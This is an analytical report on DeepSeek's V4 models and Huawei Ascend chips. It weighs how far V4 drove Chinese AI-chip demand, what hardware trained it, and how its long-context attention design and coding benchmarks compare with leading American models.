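# DeepSeek V4 on Huawei Ascend chips and the demand for Chinese AI hardware

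## AI chips, export controls and Huawei's Ascend line before V4

DeepSeek V4 is a family of large language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026, with support for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The press soon reported that Chinese technology companies were rushing to order the chips. In May, commentators cited V4's coding and long-context results as proof that Chinese hardware can support competitive frontier models. Whether V4 drove the demand depends largely on what was already pushing Chinese companies to buy the chips, and whether it proves the commentators' claim depends largely on what DeepSeek used them for.

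Investors linked V4 to demand for Ascend chips. Shares in SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong on the day of the release (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek, which belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes its main models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own hardware. A model release can affect chip sales because a company that wants to run V4 itself must own or rent capable chips.

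### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, while Huawei calls its own NPUs and sells them under the Ascend name. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word.

Four figures describe an accelerator: arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of its links to other chips. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, and it depends on how many bits each number takes up. Numbers in FP8 and FP4, formats of 8 and 4 bits, need less memory and multiply faster than 16-bit numbers but are less precise, and only a chip with circuits for a format gets the full benefit. Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth determines how fast the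 chip can read it. To make reading fast, accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies in the same package as the processor. Link speed matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text. To produce each new token, the chip reads the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens that saves recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the chip does little arithmetic for each number it fetches at this stage, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. The cache also grows with the length of the conversation. DeepSeek-V3, the company's model of December 2024, compresses it to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Even at that rate, a context window of a million tokens (the number a model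 can take into account at once) would fill about 70 gigabytes, more than half the memory of Huawei's best chip of 2025.

Link speed matters particularly to DeepSeek because its models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This reduces computation, but the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel between chips to reach its experts and return.

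Zhao and colleagues calculated the maximum speed this allows. They assume 32 tokens per chip, nine experts per token and about 7,000 numbers per token, each sent as one byte and returned as two. That makes roughly 6 megabytes per layer, which takes 121 microseconds over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek alternates two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer. Over V3's 61 layers the total is 14.76 milliseconds per token, so a user could receive at most 67 tokens a second. With Nvidia's links, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, the limit is about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical best cases, but the gap between them explains why Huawei put so much effort into the supernode (or SuperPOD), in which fast links make many Ascend chips work as one large computer.

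### Why a chip can suit one job and not another

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training is much smaller and adapts the model to tasks such as writing code. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

The stages can take place on different chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out that Anthropic served its Claude 4 models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. They also describe a possible future in which Chinese companies pre-train on one Nvidia chip, post-train on another and serve the result to the public partly on Ascends. Good performance on an Ascend chip is therefore no evidence that a model was trained on one.

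Running a model on a chip is also not strong evidence that the chip could train one. Training is mostly arithmetic, while token generation is mostly memory traffic, so a chip with modest arithmetic and good memory can be decent at inference but poor at training. Faults also do more damage in training. When a chip fails during inference, the operator loses a few requests and sends the rest to other chips. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so one failure or slow link can hold up all of them, and small numerical errors can build up until the run is useless. Post-training falls somewhere between. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Patel and colleagues note that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating those attempts, which is inference.

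Software adds another barrier. Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN. Each layer includes a driver, a runtime that schedules the work, and libraries of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation. Engineers usually have to tune kernels for each type of chip, but most developers write in a framework such as PyTorch and never work on kernels directly. Huawei supplies an adapter for PyTorch, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the porting of existing workloads as "almost friction-free".

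Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, ran DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, on Ascend chips. To serve it efficiently, they wrote new kernels for DeepSeek's attention method and for communication between the model's experts. They also converted the model's numbers to 8-bit integers because the chip has no native FP8 support. Each Huawei chip generated 1,943 tokens a second, while DeepSeek's own Nvidia H800s averaged 1,850 each. The comparison is loose because Huawei ran a controlled test with short contexts, while the DeepSeek figure comes from a live service. Still, the result makes Ascend a credible platform for inference by mid-2025, at least with Huawei's engineers doing the work.

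A developer without that help has to redo years of CUDA tuning for every unusual part of a model. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Chinese technology executive who considered CUDA's ecosystem a bigger advantage for Nvidia than its chips. Huawei promised to make CANN open source by the end of 2025 and planned to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years on open-source computing and its developer ecosystem.

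### US controls and Beijing's response

The US restricted Huawei before it restricted AI chips. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 it controlled exports of Nvidia's leading accelerators, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, and a year later the department controlled those too. Nvidia then released the H20, a version of the H100 that was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, and it became the strongest chip Nvidia could sell in China.

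The H20's good memory made it useful for inference. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip. According to a company filing (NVIDIA, 2025), the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement was imposed, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In August the Trump administration approved sales again in return for 15% of the proceeds.

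By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's cyberspace regulator raised security concerns about the H20 in July, and in August the authorities urged companies to avoid it. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the earlier policy as a presumption of denial, which formally changed to case-by-case review only in January 2026. Supporters of looser controls said that sales would keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers, while opponents said that they would fill a gap China could not yet fill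 itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, rates the H200 as far better for training than any other chip then available in China.

Whether the controls created the market for Chinese chips is also disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that they encourage Chinese rivals, as Fortune (2025) reported. Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Both can be right, because China's policy came first, but the events of 2025 gave buyers who preferred Nvidia a practical reason to follow it, since Washington or Beijing could cut off their supply at a few weeks' notice.

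### The Ascend 910B and 910C

Huawei's two main accelerators in this period were the 910B, with one compute die, and the 910C, which puts two dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. *SMC-AI* (2026), a study of atomic simulations on AI chips, lists 128 gigabytes of memory and 3.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth for the two-die Ascend package, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for an Nvidia GPU. Huawei was roughly level in memory, but the Council on Foreign Relations analysis cites DeepSeek researchers who put the 910C's overall performance at 60% of that of the H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022.

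Huawei compensated by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix384 supernode connects 384 of them across 48 servers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) identifies the chips as 910Cs. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei could make differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). According to IEEE ComSoc, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.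 Their count includes chips from a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made for Huawei in breach of the controls. Kessler may have left that stockpile out.

Patel and colleagues expected memory, rather than processor dies, to become the limit on Huawei's output. The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and the deadline. China's total stock of 13 million was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Once it ran out, they expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Huawei's output would then fall by more than half that year, when the company reportedly planned to double it.

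Ten months before V4 came out, Kessler also told Congress that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand. When Ascend chips are already in short supply, new demand lengthens the queue before it raises sales.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend

DeepSeek had built its reputation on Nvidia hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. R1, which has the same architecture, made the company famous after its release on 20 January 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models still generated most of their tokens on Western chips, and that DeepSeek and its Chinese peers trained mainly on Nvidia hardware.

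On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend chips after R1, and that DeepSeek had run into persistent technical problems while training its successor, R2, on them. Huawei reportedly sent engineers to DeepSeek's site, but the team could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. R2 had been due in May, but DeepSeek's releases for the rest of 2025 were updates of V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* gives the fullest account of the Financial Times report.

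The story rests on three unnamed people. The Reuters article *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025) repeated it the same day without adding a source. Patel and colleagues lent it some support by also writing that Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, but they did not say how they knew. It is unclear from these accounts whether the runs failed in pre-training or post-training. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the problems were stability, the connections between chips and the quality of the software, which are causes one would expect. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the trouble "growing pains" and expected Huawei to catch up eventually.

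A week later DeepSeek released V3.1 and said the model's number format, a variant of FP8, suited Chinese chips due out soon. The 910C does not support FP8 natively, so DeepSeek was preparing for a later generation. Huawei's next flagships, the 950PR and 950DT, were scheduled for 2026.

### Cambricon's sales after R1

In one earlier case, a DeepSeek model seemed to lift sales of Chinese chips. Cambricon, a Beijing company that competes with Huawei in accelerators, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan ($403 million) for the first half of 2025, up 4,347.8% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Cambricon posts $403 million revenue in first half of 2025* (2025). It made a profit of just over 1 billion yuan after a loss of 533 million. Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, attribute the result to Beijing's encouragement of domestic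 technology in the AI boom that followed R1.

The 44-fold rise in Cambricon's revenue overstates R1's effect because it is measured from an unusually weak half-year, when revenue was about 65 million yuan. The analyst Stacy Rasgon told Fortune (2025) that the company had gone from "tiny to small". Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026) gives revenue for the whole of 2025 as 6.5 billion yuan, more than five times the 2024 figure. Revenue in 2024 must then have been above 1 billion yuan, nearly all of it in the second half, before R1 came out. Sales in the first half of 2025 were two to three times those of the previous six months, which is still fast growth, but sales had started climbing before R1's release.

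Cambricon's growth in the first half of 2025 had other causes too. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Cambricon's Breakneck Growth Starts to Slow* (2026) credits the April licence rule on the H20, which took the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China off the market for almost half of that period. We can't tell from the half-year totals how much of the growth came from the rule and how much from demand created by DeepSeek's models. The rise in Cambricon's share price is easier to link to DeepSeek. The company's market value doubled to $80 billion in August 2025, the month DeepSeek released V3.1 and made its announcement about domestic chips, but the half-year Cambricon was then reporting on had ended seven weeks before the model's release.

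## Before the release: early access for Huawei and advance orders, January to April 2026

On 9 January 2026 The Information, a US technology news site, reported that DeepSeek would release V4 within weeks and that the model would be strong at coding, citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan. The industry then expected V4 around the Lunar New Year in mid-February, but DeepSeek did not release it until 24 April. The company did not respond to Reuters' questions in the meantime, and most of what the public learned about V4 and its chips came from unnamed sources.

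### Early access for Chinese chip makers

In February, two sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Chinese chip makers, including Huawei, a several-week head start to tune their software for V4. The American chip makers Nvidia and AMD had received no access. Developers usually share a major model with both companies before release, according to the Reuters story in The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* (2026).

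The education company DeepLearning.AI explains in *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* that chip makers use early access mainly to make inference efficient on their hardware. Their engineers load the unreleased model and look for operations that their existing kernels handle slowly or not at all. They write new kernels for these operations, often fusing several into one to reduce how often data moves to and from memory. They also decide how to spread the model over many chips, convert its weights to number formats the chip supports, and check that its answers still match the developer's. The results go into the programs that customers use to serve models, such as the open-source vLLM. Huawei's engineers had done similar work for R1, but only after DeepSeek published it.

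Nvidia had previously given DeepSeek this kind of help and more. In January, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek improve R1. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quotes Nvidia's description of the work as "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800.

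Losing early access to V4 seems to have done Nvidia little harm. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the effect on Nvidia and AMD would be minimal because most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models. He added that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to tune a model for a chip from months to weeks. On release day, Nvidia's developer site had instructions for running V4 on Blackwell, the company's newest generation of chips in wide use.

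The head start mattered more for the Chinese chip makers. Before V4, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, only Nvidia could support a new model on the day it came out, and other chips usually lagged by months. Huawei and Cambricon both supported V4 on its release day.

Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek made the decision. Bajarin thought it was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage. A more ordinary explanation is that Nvidia's software already ran DeepSeek's models well and the Chinese chips needed the extra time.

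### Months of rewriting

On 3 April The Information reported that DeepSeek had spent the previous few months working with Huawei and Cambricon to rewrite parts of V4's underlying code and test it. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) attributes this claim to two people close to DeepSeek. TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that the work delayed the release, citing the trade publication EE Times China, which credits The Information.

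The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in a report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, also linked the delay to Huawei's chips, but attributed it to different work, moving DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia to Ascend. It said changes in how the company made decisions slowed it further. 36Kr also reported a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. According to one insider, DeepSeek was having to adapt to new chips at the time, and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. This fits the Financial Times report about R2.

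The difference between the two accounts matters because moving a training framework is much harder than preparing a finished model for inference. Training needs extra kernels to compute how each weight should change. If 36Kr is right, DeepSeek kept trying to train on Ascend after the R2 runs failed. An earlier report supports this. In August 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times story, three people told The Information that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei chips, following government pressure on technology companies. But neither that decision nor months of work on the framework would show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips.

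### Orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The Information also reported on 3 April, in the first news of a rush for Huawei's chips, that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese technology companies had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips to prepare for V4. The companies wanted to sell access to the model through their cloud services and build it into their own applications. Their orders had pushed up the price of the Ascend 950PR by 20% in the preceding weeks.

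The figures for both the orders and the price came from five people with direct knowledge of the purchases. Many outlets repeated them without adding sources of their own. Reuters attributed the orders to The Information and got no immediate reply from Huawei or DeepSeek. TrendForce credited the price rise to EE Times China, which relied on The Information for other parts of the same story, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

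If the five people were right, these orders are good evidence that V4 raised demand for Ascend chips, because the buyers had V4 in mind and ordered before its release. They are weaker evidence of how much, because The Information's account gives no breakdown by company and "hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or several times that. Huawei was not due to start mass production of the 950PR until that month, so the buyers were reserving future output.

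The buyers also had few alternatives. Disagreements in both the US and China over the terms of sale were holding up shipments of Nvidia's H200 (Baptista, Wang and Pan, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, 2026). A cloud company that needed more computing power in spring 2026 might well have ordered the 950PR to run other models. V4 could have determined when these companies ordered, or how many chips they ordered, without being the main reason they bought from Huawei.

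The price rise is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Huawei could not quickly make more chips, so even a modest increase in orders could have pushed the price up sharply. The 20% rise shows that buyers wanted more chips than Huawei could promise them, but we cannot tell from it how many came because of V4.

The companies ordered the 950PR, which TrendForce describes as mainly an inference chip, so they were preparing to run V4 for their customers. TrendForce expected the 950DT, which Huawei designed for training, by the end of 2026. The orders are weak evidence of whether the companies thought Huawei's chips could train a similar model.

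### How the forecasts compared with the release

Some outlets overstated The Information's April report, which said that V4 "will be able to run" on Huawei's latest chips. *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*, an article in The Decoder that cites the report, described a model that would run only on Huawei hardware. V4 ran on Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia chips from the day it was released.

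The forecasts of the model's size were also inaccurate. Gizchina collected the most common ones in *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale*, and DeepSeek's engineers give the actual figures in their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| | Forecast | Released on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro); 284 billion (V4-Flash) |
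| Parameters active per token | 32 to 37 billion | 49 billion (V4-Pro); 13 billion (V4-Flash) |
| Context window | 1 million tokens, unconfirmed | 1 million tokens |
| Chips for inference | "Entirely" Huawei | Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia |

The upper forecast for active parameters, 37 billion, is the same as V3's figure, so forecasters may have carried it over. V4-Pro turned out to have more total and active parameters than expected, which made it harder to serve. A company that had planned its chip orders around a trillion-parameter model would have needed about 60% more memory to hold V4-Pro's weights in the same number format.

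### Which chips trained V4

The first report about V4's training hardware came in December 2025, before the model had a public name. Six people told The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Buyers had shipped the chips to data centres in countries that may import them, then taken the servers apart and sent the pieces to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives the number of chips as 2,000 to 2,300.

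Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and that smuggling of this kind seemed "far-fetched", though it would pursue any tip. It did not deny outright that the smuggling had happened. PhoneArena also notes that the US Justice Department had recently broken up a ring that smuggled more than $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100s and H200s into China. Large-scale smuggling was clearly possible, whether or not DeepSeek benefited from it.

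On 23 February an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of them and publicly credit Huawei's chips instead. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) treats the official's statement as government confirmation of the earlier report, although it came from only one person. Nvidia declined to comment this time.

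Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, argued that the use of smuggled Blackwells showed how short China was of its own AI chips. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek went to great trouble to obtain Nvidia hardware while its government was urging it to use Huawei's.

DeepSeek's own position is difficult to establish. PhoneArena wrote in December that the company denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend 910Cs. The article gives no source for this, and no first-hand statement from DeepSeek is known. OODA Loop's *China’s DeepSeek Uses Banned Nvidia Chips for AI Model* says that a DeepSeek representative did not immediately respond to the smuggling report. The reported denial may be genuine, but it is weak evidence.

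Hours after the release, Huawei claimed more specifically that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. Baptista and colleagues also attribute the claim to Huawei, not to DeepSeek. The chips were probably 910Cs or older, since Huawei had barely begun producing the 950PR.

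Huawei claimed that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, which could have been post-training. Even if they had done all of V4-Flash's pre-training, other chips would have done most of the pre-training for V4-Flash and V4-Pro combined. Pre-training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion, so V4-Flash accounts for about a fifth of the total.

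In describing V4's training framework, DeepSeek's engineers do not name the chips they used. They say the framework builds on the one for V3, which they trained on H800s. They mention Ascend when discussing expert parallelism, which places a model's experts on different chips. They tested a method that overlaps communication with computation, using both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. It made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster, and tasks such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times faster. These tests show that DeepSeek had V4's inference code working on Ascend. They may hint that Ascend had a role in post-training, but they are not evidence that it was used for pre-training.

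Other details in *DeepSeek-V4* indicate that DeepSeek wrote at least some of its training code for Nvidia chips, though some training on Ascend remains possible. To make training runs exactly repeatable, the engineers rewrote parts of the backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the weights, which is used in training but not in inference. They explain the changes in terms of "SMs", or streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the computing units in its GPUs. They also checked kernels bit by bit against versions written by hand in CUDA.

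Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, gave the first published technical evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips. A model's weights start out as computer-generated random numbers, and training alters them without erasing every trace of the starting values. DePue recovered those traces from published models and searched for the combination of hardware and settings that would reproduce them. V4-Flash matched Blackwell, and DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same Chinese companies matched Hopper, the previous Nvidia generation. That result is plausible for DeepSeek, which was open about its hardware in that period and used H800s, which are Hopper chips.

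The match shows that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's initial weights on Nvidia Blackwell chips. DePue notes that this supports, but does not prove, training on the same chips. A developer could create the weights on one machine and train them on another, but a training job normally creates them on the cluster where it begins, so V4-Flash most likely started pre-training on Blackwells. V4-Flash is the only model for which Huawei claimed a share of the training, and that claim can still be true if Ascend chips took over for a later stage.

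## The April 2026 release: V4's design and its coding and long-context results

Commentators who cited V4 in May 2026 as proof of what Chinese hardware can do relied on its coding and long-context scores, which were close to those of the best American models. Most of these scores came from DeepSeek's own tests. A week after the release, US government evaluators put V4 further behind, mainly because of tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

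V4 comes in two open-weight sizes, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active per token) and V4-Flash (284 billion, 13 billion active). Both can take in a million tokens, or roughly 1,500 pages. V4-Pro has 61 layers with 384 experts each, and these experts hold nearly all of its parameters. For each token, a router picks six of the 384 experts in a layer, and one additional expert handles every token. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters per token, compared with 5.5% for V3.

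Users can choose how much the models reason before answering. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, V4-Pro solved 56.8% of the problems when it answered immediately and 93.5% in Max, its longest reasoning mode. The V4 scores below are from Max mode unless otherwise noted.

### Why long contexts are expensive

A language model uses a step called attention to relate the words of a text to each other. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every earlier token to get a relevance score for each. It then averages the values, weighted by those scores, and passes the result on.

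The number of comparisons for each token therefore grows in proportion to its position in the text, so the millionth token needs about a million comparisons in each layer. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons per layer in total, so doubling the length quadruples the work. For a million tokens, the total is about 500 billion.

Memory is the other cost, because the KV cache has to hold the keys and values of every earlier token.

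DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had already reduced the computation. A small scoring component picked the most relevant earlier tokens, and the model ran full attention only on those. But V3.2 still had to store an entry for every token, because any of them might become relevant later.

### How V4 shortens the cache

V4 stores fewer entries in the first place by using two kinds of attention, which alternate from layer to layer through almost the whole model.

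Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry, a weighted average with learned weights. Each average also includes the 4 tokens before its own block, so neighbouring entries overlap and the boundaries between blocks are less sharp. A component DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer then scores the entries. It compares a short key for each entry with 64 short queries for the current token, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest using learned weights. Only the highest-scoring entries go through the full attention step, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.

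Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves so few entries that the model can attend to all of them instead of selecting some. The layers that use this method give the model a coarse view of the entire text, while the other layers let it attend to a few passages in more detail.

Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. The model can use a compressed entry only once its block is complete, so without this window it would have no access to earlier tokens in an unfinished block. Recent tokens also tend to matter most for predicting the next one.

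With a full context of a million tokens, V4-Pro's compressed sparse attention layers shorten the context to 250,000 entries (1,000,000 ÷ 4), and the model reads 1,024 of them in each layer. Its heavily compressed attention layers shorten the context to about 7,800 entries (1,000,000 ÷ 128), all of which the model reads.

| Type of layer | Entries stored | Entries read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
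| Ordinary attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed sparse attention | 250,000 | 1,024, plus 128 recent tokens |
| Heavily compressed attention | About 7,800 | About 7,800, plus 128 recent tokens |

The 1,024 selected entries represent about 4,100 tokens, so each of these layers examines about 0.4% of the text for each new token. The selection can differ between tokens and between layers, so the model can use many different passages in one answer. The indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries. That work grows with the length of the text, but each comparison takes little compute because the keys are short and the indexer runs in FP4.

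For a million tokens, two neighbouring layers together store about 258,000 cache entries, where ordinary attention would store 2 million. The dimensions published in *DeepSeek-V4* imply a total cache of about 5 gigabytes at that length, whereas V3 would have needed about 70 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's engineers estimate that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache, and that V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. They calculated these figures from the design, and actual speed also depends on the chip and its software. In a short conversation, however, attention takes up little of the computation, so V4-Pro, which has a third more active parameters than V3.2, should need more computation per token than V3.2 does.

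DeepSeek pre-trained the models to handle long texts in stages, starting with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and extending them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4-Flash used attention without selection for its first trillion tokens, and DeepSeek switched selection on when sequences reached 64,000 tokens. V4-Pro's initial stage was longer. The team also added more long documents to the training data, especially scientific papers and technical reports.

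### Stability and post-training

DeepSeek also changed how layers pass information to each other. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a single running signal. V4 keeps four parallel signals and mixes them at every layer, which gives the model more room to carry information forward. Mixing can also amplify the signals. If each of V4-Pro's 61 layers made them 10% stronger, they would be more than 300 times as strong by the end. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring the numbers in each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1, so that mixing only averages the signals.

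Training was still unstable. The model's error sometimes jumped suddenly, which the engineers traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. They found two remedies, capping the extreme values and letting the router choose experts using a slightly older version of the model's parameters. The second made training about 20% slower while it was in use, so the system turned it on only after a jump. The engineers say they do not fully understand why either remedy works.

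In post-training, DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one model, which wrote its own answers and learned to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token.

Much of V4's coding ability probably comes from post-training and from reasoning at length. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored higher than V3.2 on one standard programming test, HumanEval (76.8 to 62.8), but lower on another, BigCodeBench (59.2 to 63.9).

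DeepSeek acknowledges that V4's design is "relatively complex" and plans to simplify it in later models. The complexity also makes V4 harder to port between chips, since most of its unusual parts need their own kernels.

### Coding results

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with three leading American models of the time: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. It also compared V4-Pro with two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. The table gives the main coding and long-context scores, with a dash where DeepSeek reported none.

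| Test | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 3206 | 3052 | – | 3168 | 3052 | – |
| SWE-Verified (%) | 80.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| SWE-Pro (%) | 55.4 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | 67.9 | 56.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
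| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 83.5 | 78.7 | 92.9 | – | 76.3 | – |
| CorpusQA, 1 million tokens (%) | 62.0 | 60.5 | 71.7 | – | 53.8 | – |

V4-Pro did best on contest problems, which are short, self-contained, and have answers that a program can check. On LiveCodeBench, which collects such problems from programming competitions, V4-Pro had the highest score of the models DeepSeek listed.

Codeforces is a programming competition site that rates its human contestants much as chess players are rated. DeepSeek estimated a rating for V4-Pro from 114 problems from 14 top-division contests held between May and November 2025. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek repeatedly drew ten of them in random order and treated these as successive attempts. For each solved problem, the model received the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failures. The resulting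 rating of 3206 is slightly above GPT-5.4's and would place V4-Pro 23rd among human contestants. However, DeepSeek designed and ran this test itself, and the model never competed live.

V4-Pro had no such lead in tests that resemble a programmer's daily work. In SWE-Verified, a model must fix real problems that users reported in open-source projects, and its fixes must pass each project's own tests. V4-Pro solved 80.6%, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were all within half a point of it, so the test hardly separates them. On SWE-Pro, which uses longer and harder changes, V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro but trailed the other two American models and the other two Chinese models, including GLM-5.1, which scored 58.4%.

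Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks on a command line, such as building software or configuring a server. V4-Pro scored 7 points below GPT-5.4 and roughly level with the other models. V4-Flash trailed V4-Pro by 11 points, the largest gap between the two on any of the benchmarks. It came close to V4-Pro on contest problems and SWE-Verified, even though it has only about a quarter as many active parameters.

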